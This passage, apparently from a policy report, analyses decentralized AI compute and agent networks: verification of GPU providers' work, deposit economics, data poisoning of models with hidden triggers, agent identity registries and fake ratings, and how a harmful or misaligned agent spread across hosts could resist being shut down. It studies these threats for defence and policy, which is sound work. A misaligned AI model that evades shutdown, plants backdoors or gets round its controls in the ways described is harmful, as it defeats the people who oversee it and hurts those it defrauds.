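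Repeating a calculation can give slightly different results, because different GPUs add numbers in different orders and round them differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) allows for this by using a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while producing an answer. The fingerprint records the 128 largest activations in the last layer at regular intervals, since rounding affects large values least, and takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker runs the finished answer through the correct model, which is much faster than generating it, and tests whether the activations are close enough to the fingerprint.

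In tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. They warn that a slightly retrained model or a small change to the prompt would be much harder to detect. A provider could also write the answer with a cheaper model and use the expensive one only to produce the fingerprint that TOPLOC checks.

Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, used TOPLOC in May 2025 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Outsiders' machines wrote answers to math and coding problems, and the company's own machines trained the model on them (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Extra checks covered some of the gaps. If the large model assigned very low probabilities to some of an answer's words, a smaller model had probably written it. A fixed formula chose each machine's problems so that nobody could pick the easy ones.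 A machine whose file failed the checks lost its place and was penalized. The validators were trusted machines, and a central service assigned the work.

### Settling a dispute

A customer can give the same job to two providers and investigate only if their results differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how a referee with an ordinary computer can then find out which provider is wrong. Both providers send short codes that summarize their model at, say, 20 points during training. The referee finds the first point where the codes differ, and the providers repeat the stretch of training just before it, sending codes more often, until the dispute narrows to one training step. The referee then calculates the first operation in that step on which the providers disagree. With 20 points at each stage, the providers repeat less than 6 percent of the training.

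The method identifies the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If two providers return the same false result, there is no dispute, and a customer may not know whether the same person owns both. The method also takes at least twice as much computation as doing the job once. The software that makes different GPUs round identically added about 60 percent to the computing time for a small model. A cryptographic proof that every calculation is correct takes far more computation, at least 10,000 times as much as the job itself.

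Someone must also be able to punish the loser of a dispute. In *EigenAI* (2026), a randomly chosen committee repeats the disputed calculation, and if enough members find a mismatch (two thirds, for example), the provider forfeits its deposit.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit can make cheating unprofitable even when most of it goes undetected. Suppose a cheat gains g if nobody notices and loses a deposit of S if somebody does, and the probability of detection is q. On average, the cheat gains (1 − q)g and loses qS. Cheating does not pay when

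qS > (1 − q)g, or S > g(1 − q)/q.

This assumes that a cheat who gets caught does not keep the gain, for instance because the customer has not paid yet. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers a service that pays on delivery of an answer. The cheat then keeps the gain even when caught, so the deposit has to be at least g/q. The table applies both rules to a gain of $100, using the detection rates for an auditor who repeats 10 of 200 steps.

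| Bad steps | Chance of detection | Deposit if the cheat loses the gain | Deposit if the cheat keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | More than $1,900 | $2,000 |
| 5 | 23% | More than $338 | $438 |
| 10 | 41% | More than $145 | $245 |

A lazy provider would gain much less than $100 from skipping one step. If all 200 steps cost $200 to compute, skipping one saves $1, and deterring that takes a deposit of just over $19. Skipping ten saves $10, and deterring that takes about $14.50. A $20 deposit would therefore deter a provider who only wants to save on computing, however many steps it considers skipping.

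The detection rate, q, is often lower than it looks. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that q is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the problem. If a network audits 10 percent of jobs and each audit has a 50 percent chance of catching cheating, q is 5 percent.

Deposits also keep out people who own a GPU but have little money. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose using a provider's unpaid earnings as its deposit. The network holds each payment for a week, and a provider caught cheating loses everything it is owed. After a week, a provider that handles 200 jobs a day has 1,400 payments at risk. By their calculation, the network then needs to repeat only about one of that provider's jobs every three days to deter cheating, even if a cheat keeps what it saved by cheating.

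A newcomer has almost nothing at risk, so the network checks it much more often, repeating about 16 jobs before a provider of this size has a full week of earnings on hold. This also discourages cheats from coming back under a new name, which is easy for spammers. But a false alarm costs an honest provider a week's income. Lin and Zhang calculate that if providers will accept losing at most 1 percent of their income this way, fewer than 0.9 percent of checks on honest work must raise a false alarm. More checking does not solve this problem, because it also produces more false alarms.

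All these calculations assume that the cheat wants money. Suppose one altered step could plant a hidden behavior worth $1 million to a competitor or a hostile government. At a 5 percent chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $19 million, which no ordinary provider could pay. An attacker using stolen money may not care about losing it, much as spammers using stolen computers would not have minded computational postage. A misaligned AI agent that rents out GPUs or joins a training run might not value money as the formula assumes either. A network has to rely on detecting and removing such attackers, since losing a deposit would not deter them.

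### Correct work on harmful data

An attacker may not need to falsify any work. Xia and colleagues do not try to address harmful training data that the provider has declared. If a customer asks a provider to train a model on examples of successful fraud, an honest provider will do so correctly, and every step the auditor repeats will match.

Data poisoning exploits the same gap against a model's owner. The attacker adds documents to the training data that teach the model a hidden behavior, such as reacting a certain way to a secret phrase. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model size they tested. The larger models had trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them. In the main experiments, the models learned only to produce nonsense, and it is less certain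 that so few documents could teach a more complicated behavior.

An attacker could post poisoned documents on the public web and hope that they end up in the training text of a model like Covenant-72B. Honest contributors would then train on them, so no check on contributors would help. The attacker could instead join the run and mix the documents into the text it was assigned. The attacker's updates would still improve the model's predictions, so Gauntlet would probably accept them. It is unclear how many documents the attacker would need, because other contributors' updates might dilute the poison and the 2025 experiments did not test this kind of training.

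Verifying contributors' software, as Avraham and colleagues did for Pluralis-8B, would not solve the problem, because approved software can also train on poisoned text. Route origin validation has a similar limit, since a spammer who legitimately holds addresses passes the check. But in an ordinary route hijack, the false claim causes the harm, so a network can prevent it by rejecting the claim. A model can be dangerous even when the provider's claim about its training data is true, so somebody has to examine the data or test the finished model to find out.

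### Who is renting the GPUs

Because the computation reveals little about a customer's purpose, governments have looked at the customer's identity. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are and report those that train certain large AI models. Banks have similar duties. A verified name gives investigators a person to question and lets a provider refuse someone it has already banned, though it does not show what that person intends to do.

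These checks have the same weaknesses as identity checks on domain name buyers, and an open rental market has just as little reason to be the first to adopt them.

Open markets can instead identify people by cryptographic keys, as Lin and Zhang propose. Anyone can create a new key for free, so a key proves nothing about its owner. The market relies on each provider's record, the earnings it has at risk and tests of its hardware. These measures protect customers from dishonest GPU owners, but not third parties whom a customer wants to harm, such as the targets of a phishing campaign written on rented GPUs. Customers could pay deposits too, but somebody would have to decide what counts as abuse, which can't be determined by repeating the calculation.

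The owner of a GPU might notice a harmful job, because Lin and Zhang's design lets owners read the prompts that ordinary customers send. Many customers don't want strangers to read their data, so Lin and Zhang plan to add a confidential service that uses hardware to hide the data from the owner. On that service, an owner who wanted to refuse harmful requests would be unable to see them.

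## Can AI agents with different owners be identified and rated?

Open GPU markets identify people by keys that anyone can create for free, and AI agents that deal with strangers have a similar problem. By 2026, engineers had several workable ways to check which web address, domain or key an agent's message comes from. None of them shows whether the agent is safe. Ratings from other users are meant to show that, but most of the raters in a large open rating system that researchers measured in 2026 appeared to be fake.

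### One order from an unknown agent

Suppose a furniture shop's server receives an order for 40 chairs, payable in 30 days. The sender is an AI agent that claims to act for a dental clinic. Before shipping, the shop needs to know which agent sent the order, whom it acts for, what it is allowed to buy and how it has behaved in the past.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The agent may really work for the clinic but have permission to spend only $500. It may have a spotless record but be following instructions that somebody planted in a web page it just read.

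Most of the competing designs focus on identifying the agent that is calling. The clinic could use a delegation token to show whom the agent acts for and what it may buy. The token is a signed statement, for example that this agent may order up to $500 of furniture until Friday. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a token separate from the agent's proof of identity, so the shop has to check both.

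### Signing each request

Websites usually recognize automated visitors by their IP address or by the name they send. Anyone can copy the name, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose that agents sign their requests instead.

The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address, such as one at assistant.example. The agent signs its order with the matching private key and includes the web address. The shop's server fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. The shop can then keep a record of the address, limit its requests or block it. The shop and the operator don't need an earlier arrangement, and the operator can change its keys without losing its history because the shop identifies it by its web address.

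The signature may cover only the shop's name, the operator's web address and an expiry time, which Meunier and Major recommend setting no more than 24 hours ahead. Until that time, somebody who obtained one signed request could attach its signature to a different order at the same shop. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page it is contacting and a fingerprint of the order, but the protocol does not require it to. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol, Cloudflare already checks these signatures for websites it protects and recommends an expiry time of about one minute.

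A valid signature proves only that someone with the operator's key signed the request. It does not show who the operator is, whether the agent is harmless or whether the clinic approved the order. An operator with a bad record can abandon its web address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognize them.

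They define no way to revoke a key either. If a thief copies the private key, the operator can remove the public key from its web address, but each shop will accept the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the public key. With the setting in Meunier and Major's example, that could take a day.

### Agent records in DNS

The clinic's agent may also need to find the shop's sales agent and check that it has reached the right one. *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes DNS-AID, which stores the details needed to do this in DNS. The clinic's agent looks up a name such as sales.shop.example and gets back a record with the server's address and the agent protocol to use, such as MCP or A2A. The record also gives the location and fingerprint of a file that describes what the sales agent can do. If the file doesn't match the fingerprint, the clinic's agent must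 not use it. DNS-AID can also lead to an index of all the shop's agents, but it cannot find a shop the clinic has never heard of.

DNSSEC, which most domain names still lack, proves that a record is genuine. DNS-AID works without it, but a forger may then be able to replace the record. Even a genuine record can lead to a malicious agent, and the description file can contain instructions meant to hijack the AI model that reads it. Mozley and colleagues therefore warn that a DNS-AID record is not a sign of trust.

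The Agent Name Service (ANS) adds a company that checks registrations. Courtney and colleagues describe a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. A criminal could register a domain that looks like the supplier's, get an ordinary web certificate for it and collect the money.

Under ANS, a registration authority first checks that the applicant controls the domain. It then issues a certificate for one version of the agent, such as version 1.0.0, and records the registration in a public log whose entries cannot be deleted. Any change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration. To revoke a registration, the registration authority cancels the certificate and adds an entry to the log. The private certificate authority should make the cancellation visible within five minutes. If a new operator takes over the domain and registers an agent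 there, the registration authority must revoke the old registration.

This might not save the $50,000. The minimum registration requires control of a domain but no proof of which company owns it, so the criminal could register the look-alike too. The payment agent would have to require optional evidence, such as the supplier's legal entity identifier, a number that identifies a company worldwide. Email has the same weakness, since a phisher who registers bank-billing.example can pass DMARC.

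### Is DNS too small or too slow?

DNS works best when an answer fits into one packet of no more than 1,232 bytes. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether all the information one agent needs to find and verify another would fit within that limit.

| Part of the answer | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The agent's web address | 108 |
| Names of the tools it offers | 494 |
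| Name of the agent protocol | 7 |
| DNSSEC signature | 296 |
| Fingerprint of the agent's certificate | 35 |
| DNS formatting | 86 |
| Total | 1,026 |

The total is 83 percent of the limit, and a newer type of signature would make it smaller. Few agents publish such records yet, so Seethiraju and colleagues instead based the estimate on the lengths of web addresses from 119,757 ordinary online services and the tool names from 13,607 MCP servers, using high but not extreme values. In the top 1 percent of those servers, tool names take up at least 1,918 characters, which would not fit. For those servers, DNS would fall back to a slower type of connection, so the size of the data does not rule DNS out.

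Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrade or Switch*, object that DNS is too slow. They expect trillions of agents, many of which will move between computers every few seconds or create short-lived helpers. They argue that a helper that misbehaves should lose its permissions immediately, but a DNS change may take 24 to 48 hours to reach everyone because some internet providers are slow to replace old records.

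This is the worst case, and Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that large providers can pick up changes in seconds. An agent can also move between computers without any DNS change if its operator keeps a fixed address and forwards the traffic, as large websites do. Slow revocation is the more convincing part of the objection, because a day is a long time to keep accepting an agent that is stealing money. But a shop can ask a credential's issuer whether it is still valid, however the shop found the agent.

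Both groups have a stake in the answer, because Seethiraju and colleagues work for Verisign, which runs .com, and Raskar and colleagues are developing a rival system. Neither group has tested the speed of DNS with large numbers of real agents.

### Registries outside DNS

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes the rival system, NANDA. Its central index holds a record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, and this record rarely changes. The record points to a longer signed document, called AgentFacts, that lists the agent's current addresses and abilities. The operator can update this document without changing the index. Other organizations can sign claims in AgentFacts, for example that the agent has passed an audit.

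These signed claims last less than five minutes, so an organization can withdraw one by not renewing it. Raskar and colleagues describe this as revocation in under a second. But a shop that relies only on the expiry time might accept a bad claim for nearly five minutes. To reject it sooner, the shop would have to check an up-to-date list of withdrawn claims every time. NANDA also lets companies keep their own registries, so an agent in a company's store might be reachable only through that store.

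A third approach puts the registry on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can rewrite. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for this on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It has one registry for identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Anyone can register an agent, and nobody can remove it. In a later version of the standard, each identity is a token that its owner can sell. The buyer also gets the agent's ratings, so a criminal could buy a good reputation.

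| Design | Root of trust | How revocation works | Who can refuse entry | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Control of a web address | The operator removes its key, and websites stop accepting it when they refresh their copies | Each website, for its own visitors | Draft of an IETF working group since September 2026 |
| DNS-AID | The DNS root, through DNSSEC | The domain owner removes the record, and old copies expire | Registrars and registries, by suspending the domain | Draft by individuals, submitted to the IETF in May 2026 |
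| ANS | Control of a domain, plus the registration authority and its log | The authority cancels the certificate and adds a log entry | The registration authority | Independent submission to the IETF in April 2026 |
| NANDA | The index and the organizations that sign claims | Claims expire within five minutes or appear on a list of withdrawn claims | The index and the company registries it points to | Research project |
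| ERC-8004 | The blockchain and the key of the token's owner | The owner can change the agent's details, but nobody can delete its history | Nobody | Draft Ethereum standard, in use since January 2026 |

Giving a registry more power to refuse entry makes it more useful against abuse, but also more like the gatekeepers of email. ERC-8004 avoids gatekeepers but leaves every user to sort good agents from bad ones.

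### What the standards bodies have taken on

The IETF has moved cautiously. When its members met in Vienna in July 2026 to discuss agent discovery, they had at least four DNS-related proposals to consider. According to the meeting notes (IETF, 2026), Eric Rescorla called internet-wide agent discovery implausible and said it was far too early to ask whether to use DNS. Others wanted the group to work on trust first, since some of the agents people discovered would be malicious. Steven Mih pointed out that many agents have no domain name, which would exclude them from any system based on domains.

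In October the IETF approved a working group on finding agents. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), limits the work to finding them on a local network, inside an organization or between organizations that already trust each other. It excludes searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities and evaluating whether to trust them. The group would do little to help the furniture shop and the clinic, which have never dealt with each other. The standard for signed requests is further along, but late. Its working group planned to submit it for approval by the end of April 2026, but in September the standard was still in its first official draft.

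The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists two early requests for public comment, one on the security of agents and one on their identity and permissions. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how existing login and permission standards can work for agents inside companies. That case is easier than the shop's because a company can register all its own agents and decide what each may do. NIST's technical guidance is usually voluntary, but Pillsbury notes that such frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand from suppliers.

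### Fifteen good versions

Verifying the sender's domain made reputations possible in email, but providers still had to build them from other evidence. Agents and their tools also need reputations built from evidence beyond a verified identity, and the unofficial Postmark tool server shows one way this can fail.

After 15 good versions, the server began copying users' emails to an outsider. Nobody had to forge an identity or steal a key to do this. Users knew which server they were using, and its record was accurate, but that record was based on earlier versions of the software.

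ANS would have given the harmful version a new number and a new certificate. But Courtney and colleagues expect rating services to attach an agent's history to its domain, so the history would carry over between versions. The harmful version would then have started with the reputation earned by the previous 15. A rating service could instead reset an agent's rating with each version, but that would penalize developers for fixing bugs, and some might delay security updates to keep their ratings.

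Changes to an AI model are even harder to track. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. Under ANS, the supplier is supposed to register the change as a new version, but the authority relies on the supplier to report it. Independent monitors can compare an agent's published files with the log, but they can't see which model is producing its answers. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what software is running to future work. If an operator rents its model from another company, that company can change the agent's behavior by updating the model, and the operator may not even know about the update.

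Other open collections of agents and tools give an attacker similar opportunities. OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own computers and can extend with "skills", packages of instructions and code, from a public market called ClawHub. Someone who publishes a useful skill there can later replace it with a harmful version, as the developer of the Postmark server did with that server. On Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and vote, a hundred votes may represent one person's opinion if that person can run a hundred agents.

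### When a good record is worth losing

A reputation works like the deposits in open GPU markets, because an agent that cheats loses it. Suppose an agent needs 90 days to build a good record, which then earns it $20 a day more than a newcomer. Starting again under a new name would cost its operator about $1,800 (20 × 90). The operator therefore has little financial reason to cheat a customer out of $500, but a strong one to steal the $50,000 in Courtney and colleagues' example.

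If the operator could use fake ratings to build a new record in an afternoon, even a $500 theft would be worth losing the old one. Reputation therefore deters cheating only if ratings are hard enough to fake that building a record takes substantial time or money.

### Fake raters

When an agent has few honest ratings, a small number of fake ones can change its average substantially. If ten honest customers give an agent an average of 40 points out of 100, and its operator adds 90 perfect scores from invented customers, the average rises to 94. ERC-8004's designers knew about the risk of such Sybil attacks. An early version of the standard accepted ratings only from clients that the agent had authorized, but a dishonest operator could easily authorize its own invented clients. A later version dropped the requirement.

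Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the system's public records on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Raters that appear to be part of a coordinated Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left once those raters are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

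Most registrations turned out to be placeholders, so the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many are in use. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, counts about 200,000 registrations across more than 23 blockchains. Its author has one agent on three of them, with a separate identity and an unconnected reputation on each.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the ratings cannot be used to judge whether an agent is trustworthy. Few come with evidence that the rater used the agent, and raters don't score the same things on the same scale. Xiong and colleagues inferred the Sybil attacks from patterns of behavior, so some of the raters they flagged as suspicious may be honest.

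Nearly three quarters of the raters on Ethereum look fake, but about 84 percent of rated agents still have at least one valid rating after suspicious ratings are removed, so a service that can recognize fake raters might recover some useful information. Another forum discussion, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, includes the argument that Ethereum's high fees keep ratings off the network and that Base is much more active. But Base also has the largest share of suspicious raters, so its additional ratings may not provide more information.

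There are also few working agents so far, so there are few real customers to leave honest ratings. The share of ratings that come from real customers could grow as agents become more useful, but the rewards for faking ratings would grow too.

Email providers largely avoided this problem by relying on their own users' reports and on blocklists they trusted, rather than averaging strangers' opinions. The furniture shop can likewise rely on its own past dealings with an agent, which no outsider can fake. But a small shop has few dealings with any one agent, and Meunier and Major provide no way for websites to share what they have learned. A company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can better rate agents and could become a gatekeeper as Gmail did.

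### Making identities expensive

Another defense is to make each identity cost money. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to a security chip in a computer or to a physical security key. The manufacturer gives each device a secret key that nobody can copy, and a registry allows only one identity per device. If a suitable device costs $30, a thousand fake raters would cost $30,000. The identity is permanent and its owner cannot sell it, unlike an ERC-8004 token.

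Experience with spam suggests a limit to Drake's design. Proof-of-work puzzles for email failed largely because spammers used other people's computers, and many hijacked computers would also contain a security chip. The design would stop an attacker from creating a thousand identities on one machine, but not from using a thousand hijacked machines whose owners had never registered them.

Many honest agents also run on rented cloud computers without a chip of their own. Drake lets them join at a lower level of trust and earn a reputation over time, so they depend on the ratings that the hardware was meant to protect. Registering hardware also doesn't verify anything about the model, so an agent on a registered device can still suddenly change its behavior. Drake accepts this and leaves judgments about behavior to independent services.

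### Tying agents to people and companies

A shop that ships 40 chairs on credit may care less about the agent than about who will pay if something goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes identity binding, which links an agent's actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. A company can't escape its debts by renaming its agent, and it remains responsible when the agent's model changes. Identity binding also helps when an agent is misaligned, because anyone who notices the harm can contact someone with a reason to stop it.

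It works less well against criminals, who can use stolen identities or shell companies, as they already do to buy domain names. A legal name is also of little use if the company is in a country whose courts won't act on a foreign shop's complaint.

The main objection is the loss of privacy. People can read most websites without giving their names. If a person's agent had to present the same verified identity everywhere, a pharmacy, a political group and a debt adviser could combine their records of that person's visits. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to an individual can expose personal information and allow tracking, and suggest keys that represent a company or a role instead. Even looking up an agent can reveal something about the person asking. NANDA's design includes a private route for these lookups, which Raskar and colleagues expect to add 30 to 60 milliseconds.

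As a compromise, the company that provides the agent could vouch for it. The clinic would have an account with the provider, which would sign the order in its own name. The shop would not automatically learn who the clinic was, but it could complain to the provider, and a court could order the provider to identify the clinic. Email providers and internet companies already stand between their customers and the public in this way.

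The compromise would favor large providers. A shop could refuse a small provider with many bad customers, but it would lose too much business if it blocked one with millions of honest customers. People who run an open model on their own computers would have no provider to vouch for them, and might end up like the club that runs its own mail server and cannot get its messages into Gmail.

De Rossi and colleagues suggest matching the checks on an agent to the value at risk, with few for ordering a pizza and many for a medical diagnosis. By that standard, the furniture shop could show its prices to any agent, take a prepaid order from one it knew nothing about, and ask for a legal name only when an agent requested credit.

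## How could a harmful model or agent be cut off when nobody owns the network?

A shop that refuses an order from a suspicious agent protects itself, but the agent keeps running and can try the next shop. Stopping it altogether requires access to the computers it runs on. A single decision can shut down a model that runs on one company's servers, as the US government showed in June 2026. No one party can shut down a model spread over many people's machines, although its operators still depend on outside companies for chips, hosting, internet connections and payments.

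### The no-off problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gave the problem its name. Long works at Pluralis Research, which later trained Pluralis-8B, and considers this the most significant long-term risk of the kind of network the laboratory wants to build. Contributors would supply computing power in return for a share in the model, which would entitle them to use it or sell access to it. Software would split the model among their machines.

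The design works only if nobody can take the model out of the network. Otherwise someone could copy the finished model to a data center, run it more cheaply and leave the contributors with nothing to sell. Long therefore wants extracting the model to require more computation than training it from scratch.

A harmful model on a network nobody owns keeps working as long as the machines still online together hold all its parts. To stop it, the machines' owners would have to disconnect at about the same time. Long expects them to be reluctant because they would lose income, and potential newcomers would have to turn down income to stay out. A model good at influencing people might also persuade them to add more machines.

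Long writes that all participants would have to withdraw, but fewer may be enough. Suppose a model is split into seven stages, and ten different machines hold copies of each stage. Switching off the ten machines that hold one stage would stop the model, even if the other 60 stayed online. The network could recover if somebody had saved that stage and could load it onto other machines, so the saved copies would have to be deleted too.

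Long also describes how a government could stop a model's training in an emergency. If the network checks only a sample of the work and relies on deposits to deter cheating, the government could join repeatedly, send bad work and accept the loss of its deposits. This would stop working if the network could check all the work with little computation. Long thinks the only remaining option might then be to disrupt communications physically. Better protection against saboteurs therefore makes a dangerous training run harder to stop. Sending bad work would probably not stop a finished model, which no longer learns from what contributors send.

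Kryś and colleagues point out that even a model anyone can download can still be controlled to some extent. Running it for many users takes specialized hardware, which is mostly in large data centers where governments can intervene. A network whose machines coordinate directly with each other could remove this means of control, and in 2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of no clear solution.

### Would decentralized development lower the overall risk?

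Long nevertheless argues that decentralized development would be safer overall than leaving advanced AI to a few companies, partly because of the power those companies would hold. If most students learned from AI tutors built on a handful of models, the owners of those models would influence how a generation saw the world. Shared ownership would spread that influence, and countries too small to train a leading model could contribute computers to one. Long also expects companies to race each other less once it is clear that pooled machines can outperform any one company's.

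Long also claims that the training data and methods would be public, so users could look for hidden behavior instead of trusting a company. Long adds that if nobody could extract the model, nobody could privately retrain it to remove its safeguards, and any change would need the agreement of many owners.

Kryś and colleagues, who are not building a network themselves, support the argument about power. They think collectively owned models could keep individuals and countries from losing influence, and that people might let a model learn from their private data if it never left their own machines. The claim about racing is weaker, because large companies can adopt any training method that works well for decentralized projects, as Kryś and colleagues observe, and several networks could race each other.

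Publishing the training plan also doesn't show what each contributor actually trained on, so it cannot rule out poisoned data, as Long claims. Owners who profit from a model may also be slow to vote for restrictions on it.

The same property that protects the model against retraining would also make it hard to stop. Neither of the large open runs of 2026 had this property, since Pluralis held every part of its model and Covenant AI published its model. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the leading models and defenses against misuse improve.

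### Control points outside the network

Companies outside an AI network can still cut off parts of it. Few have had to yet, so the speeds in the table are rough judgments based on how similar companies have handled spam, phishing and botnets.

| Control point | Who can act | How fast | Who else it affects | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Governments and chipmakers | Months to years | Honest buyers in restricted countries | Chips already sold, smuggling, and models that need less hardware |
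| Cloud hosts and GPU rental markets | The host, the market's operator or the machine's owner | Minutes to days after a convincing report | The customer's other work | Other hosts, stolen identities and privately owned machines |
| Internet providers | The host's provider, or the carriers that connect it | Hours to years, depending on their willingness | Everyone else who uses the host | New carriers, and machines spread over many connections |
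| Code and model repositories | The company that runs the site | Hours to days | Developers who use the same files | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Payments and token exchanges | Banks, card networks and exchanges | Hours to freeze an account, weeks to trace a seller | Other account holders, or everyone who owns the token | Direct cryptocurrency transfers, and contributors who work for free |
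| Large platforms | Email providers, websites and the makers of agent software | Minutes to hours | Honest agents that share an address or provider | New identities, and smaller platforms with weaker checks |

Chip supply, the slowest of these, may be the hardest to replace because few companies can make advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the restrictions themselves provide no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold.

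One proposed solution is a chip that counts its own calculations and stops at a limit set by a license. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and another four years to get enough of them into use. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips without these controls.

Cloud hosts can do more today because they already record, for billing, which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and data the work takes. Ansari reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and recognizing a training run doesn't show whether the model is harmful.

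Safeguards inside a model are easier to get around than a host's own rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to govern models in use and finds commercial technology already available for 15 of them. Someone who can retrain a model can remove its internal safeguards, but controls run by an outside platform may survive. None of the 20 was adequate against a government that ran the model itself.

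Token exchanges have the most power over networks that pay their contributors. If an exchange stops trading a network's token, GPU owners have a harder time turning their earnings into money for electricity. Delisting the token also hurts everyone who holds it honestly, and it would not affect volunteers.

### One agent in three countries

Suppose an AI agent sends false invoices to businesses and collects the payments in cryptocurrency. It uses a downloaded model and runs on rented GPUs in three countries. One copy runs at a large cloud company, another on a machine from an open rental market, and the third at a small hosting company that ignores complaints.

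Email providers can refuse the agent's messages within minutes of recognizing them, which limits the harm before anyone knows who is responsible or where the agent is running. Investigators may then be able to use records of its connections to find the three hosts, unless the agent sends all its traffic through other people's computers.

Suppose a harmful agent runs on a cloud company's servers, on machines from a rental market, and on a third host, all in different countries. The cloud company closes the account the same day, and the rental market bans the customer, but the third host does nothing. Investigators can ask the carriers that connect it to the internet to disconnect it, as carriers did with the hosting company McColo, but this would also take the host's honest customers offline. A court order from one of the other countries may have no force in the third host's country.

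A harmful agent can rent servers to replace the copies that defenders remove. If a new copy starts every six hours and defenders take 24 hours to find and remove each one, about four copies will be running at any time. If defenders need only three hours, the agent will be offline half the time. Making GPUs harder to rent also reduces the number of running copies, so the exchanges that handle the agent's money and the hosts that check new customers may matter as much as the investigators.

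Even after every copy of an agent has stopped running, a criminal may be able to start it again from a laptop. A misaligned agent that nobody wants to restart may stop permanently, as long as no saved copy is set to start by itself. The person who first launched such an agent is also likely to help by canceling its access to email and no longer paying for its GPUs, but this works only if the agent has not obtained accounts and money of its own.

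Chip controls would do little here because the GPUs are already in use, and removing the model from repositories would not delete the agent's copy. Defenders against the Conficker worm could calculate which domain names it would try next, but an agent's next host is much harder to predict.

### The dispute over compute rules

Some laws decide which models need extra oversight by how much computation went into training them. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in the EU's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in California's SB 53. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

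Splitting a training run among many buildings doesn't change a company's legal duties, because the total computation is the same, but it may make the run harder for regulators to find. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a wealthy developer that uses only groups of chips too small to require registration under the strictest current proposal, a treaty that would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

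| Rule | Threshold in operations | Estimated cost of hardware to pass it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> | $1.6 million |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | $31 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | $3.8 billion |

The run at California's threshold is ten times as large as the one at the EU's but costs more than 120 times as much, because coordinating thousands of small sites wastes computation. Rahman estimates that the larger run's model would still be only about as good as one trained in the usual way with 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

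These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments behind them. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training at once. Rahman also assumed in the simulation that the developer has enough good training text and can keep the operation secret for up to two years. Rahman thinks the basic finding would hold under different assumptions, but that the exact numbers are very uncertain above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

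Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think the worry is overstated. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the news site Transformer, they say that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough computation for a leading model, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies can share information about customers who rent from several of them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, needs less communication between chips, so a shift toward it could make this monitoring harder.

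Rahman's cost figures are partly compatible with this view. Few organizations can spend $3.8 billion on hardware, let alone secretly, but thousands could spend $31 million. Hidden training is therefore a bigger problem for rules with low thresholds than for rules aimed only at the most advanced models.

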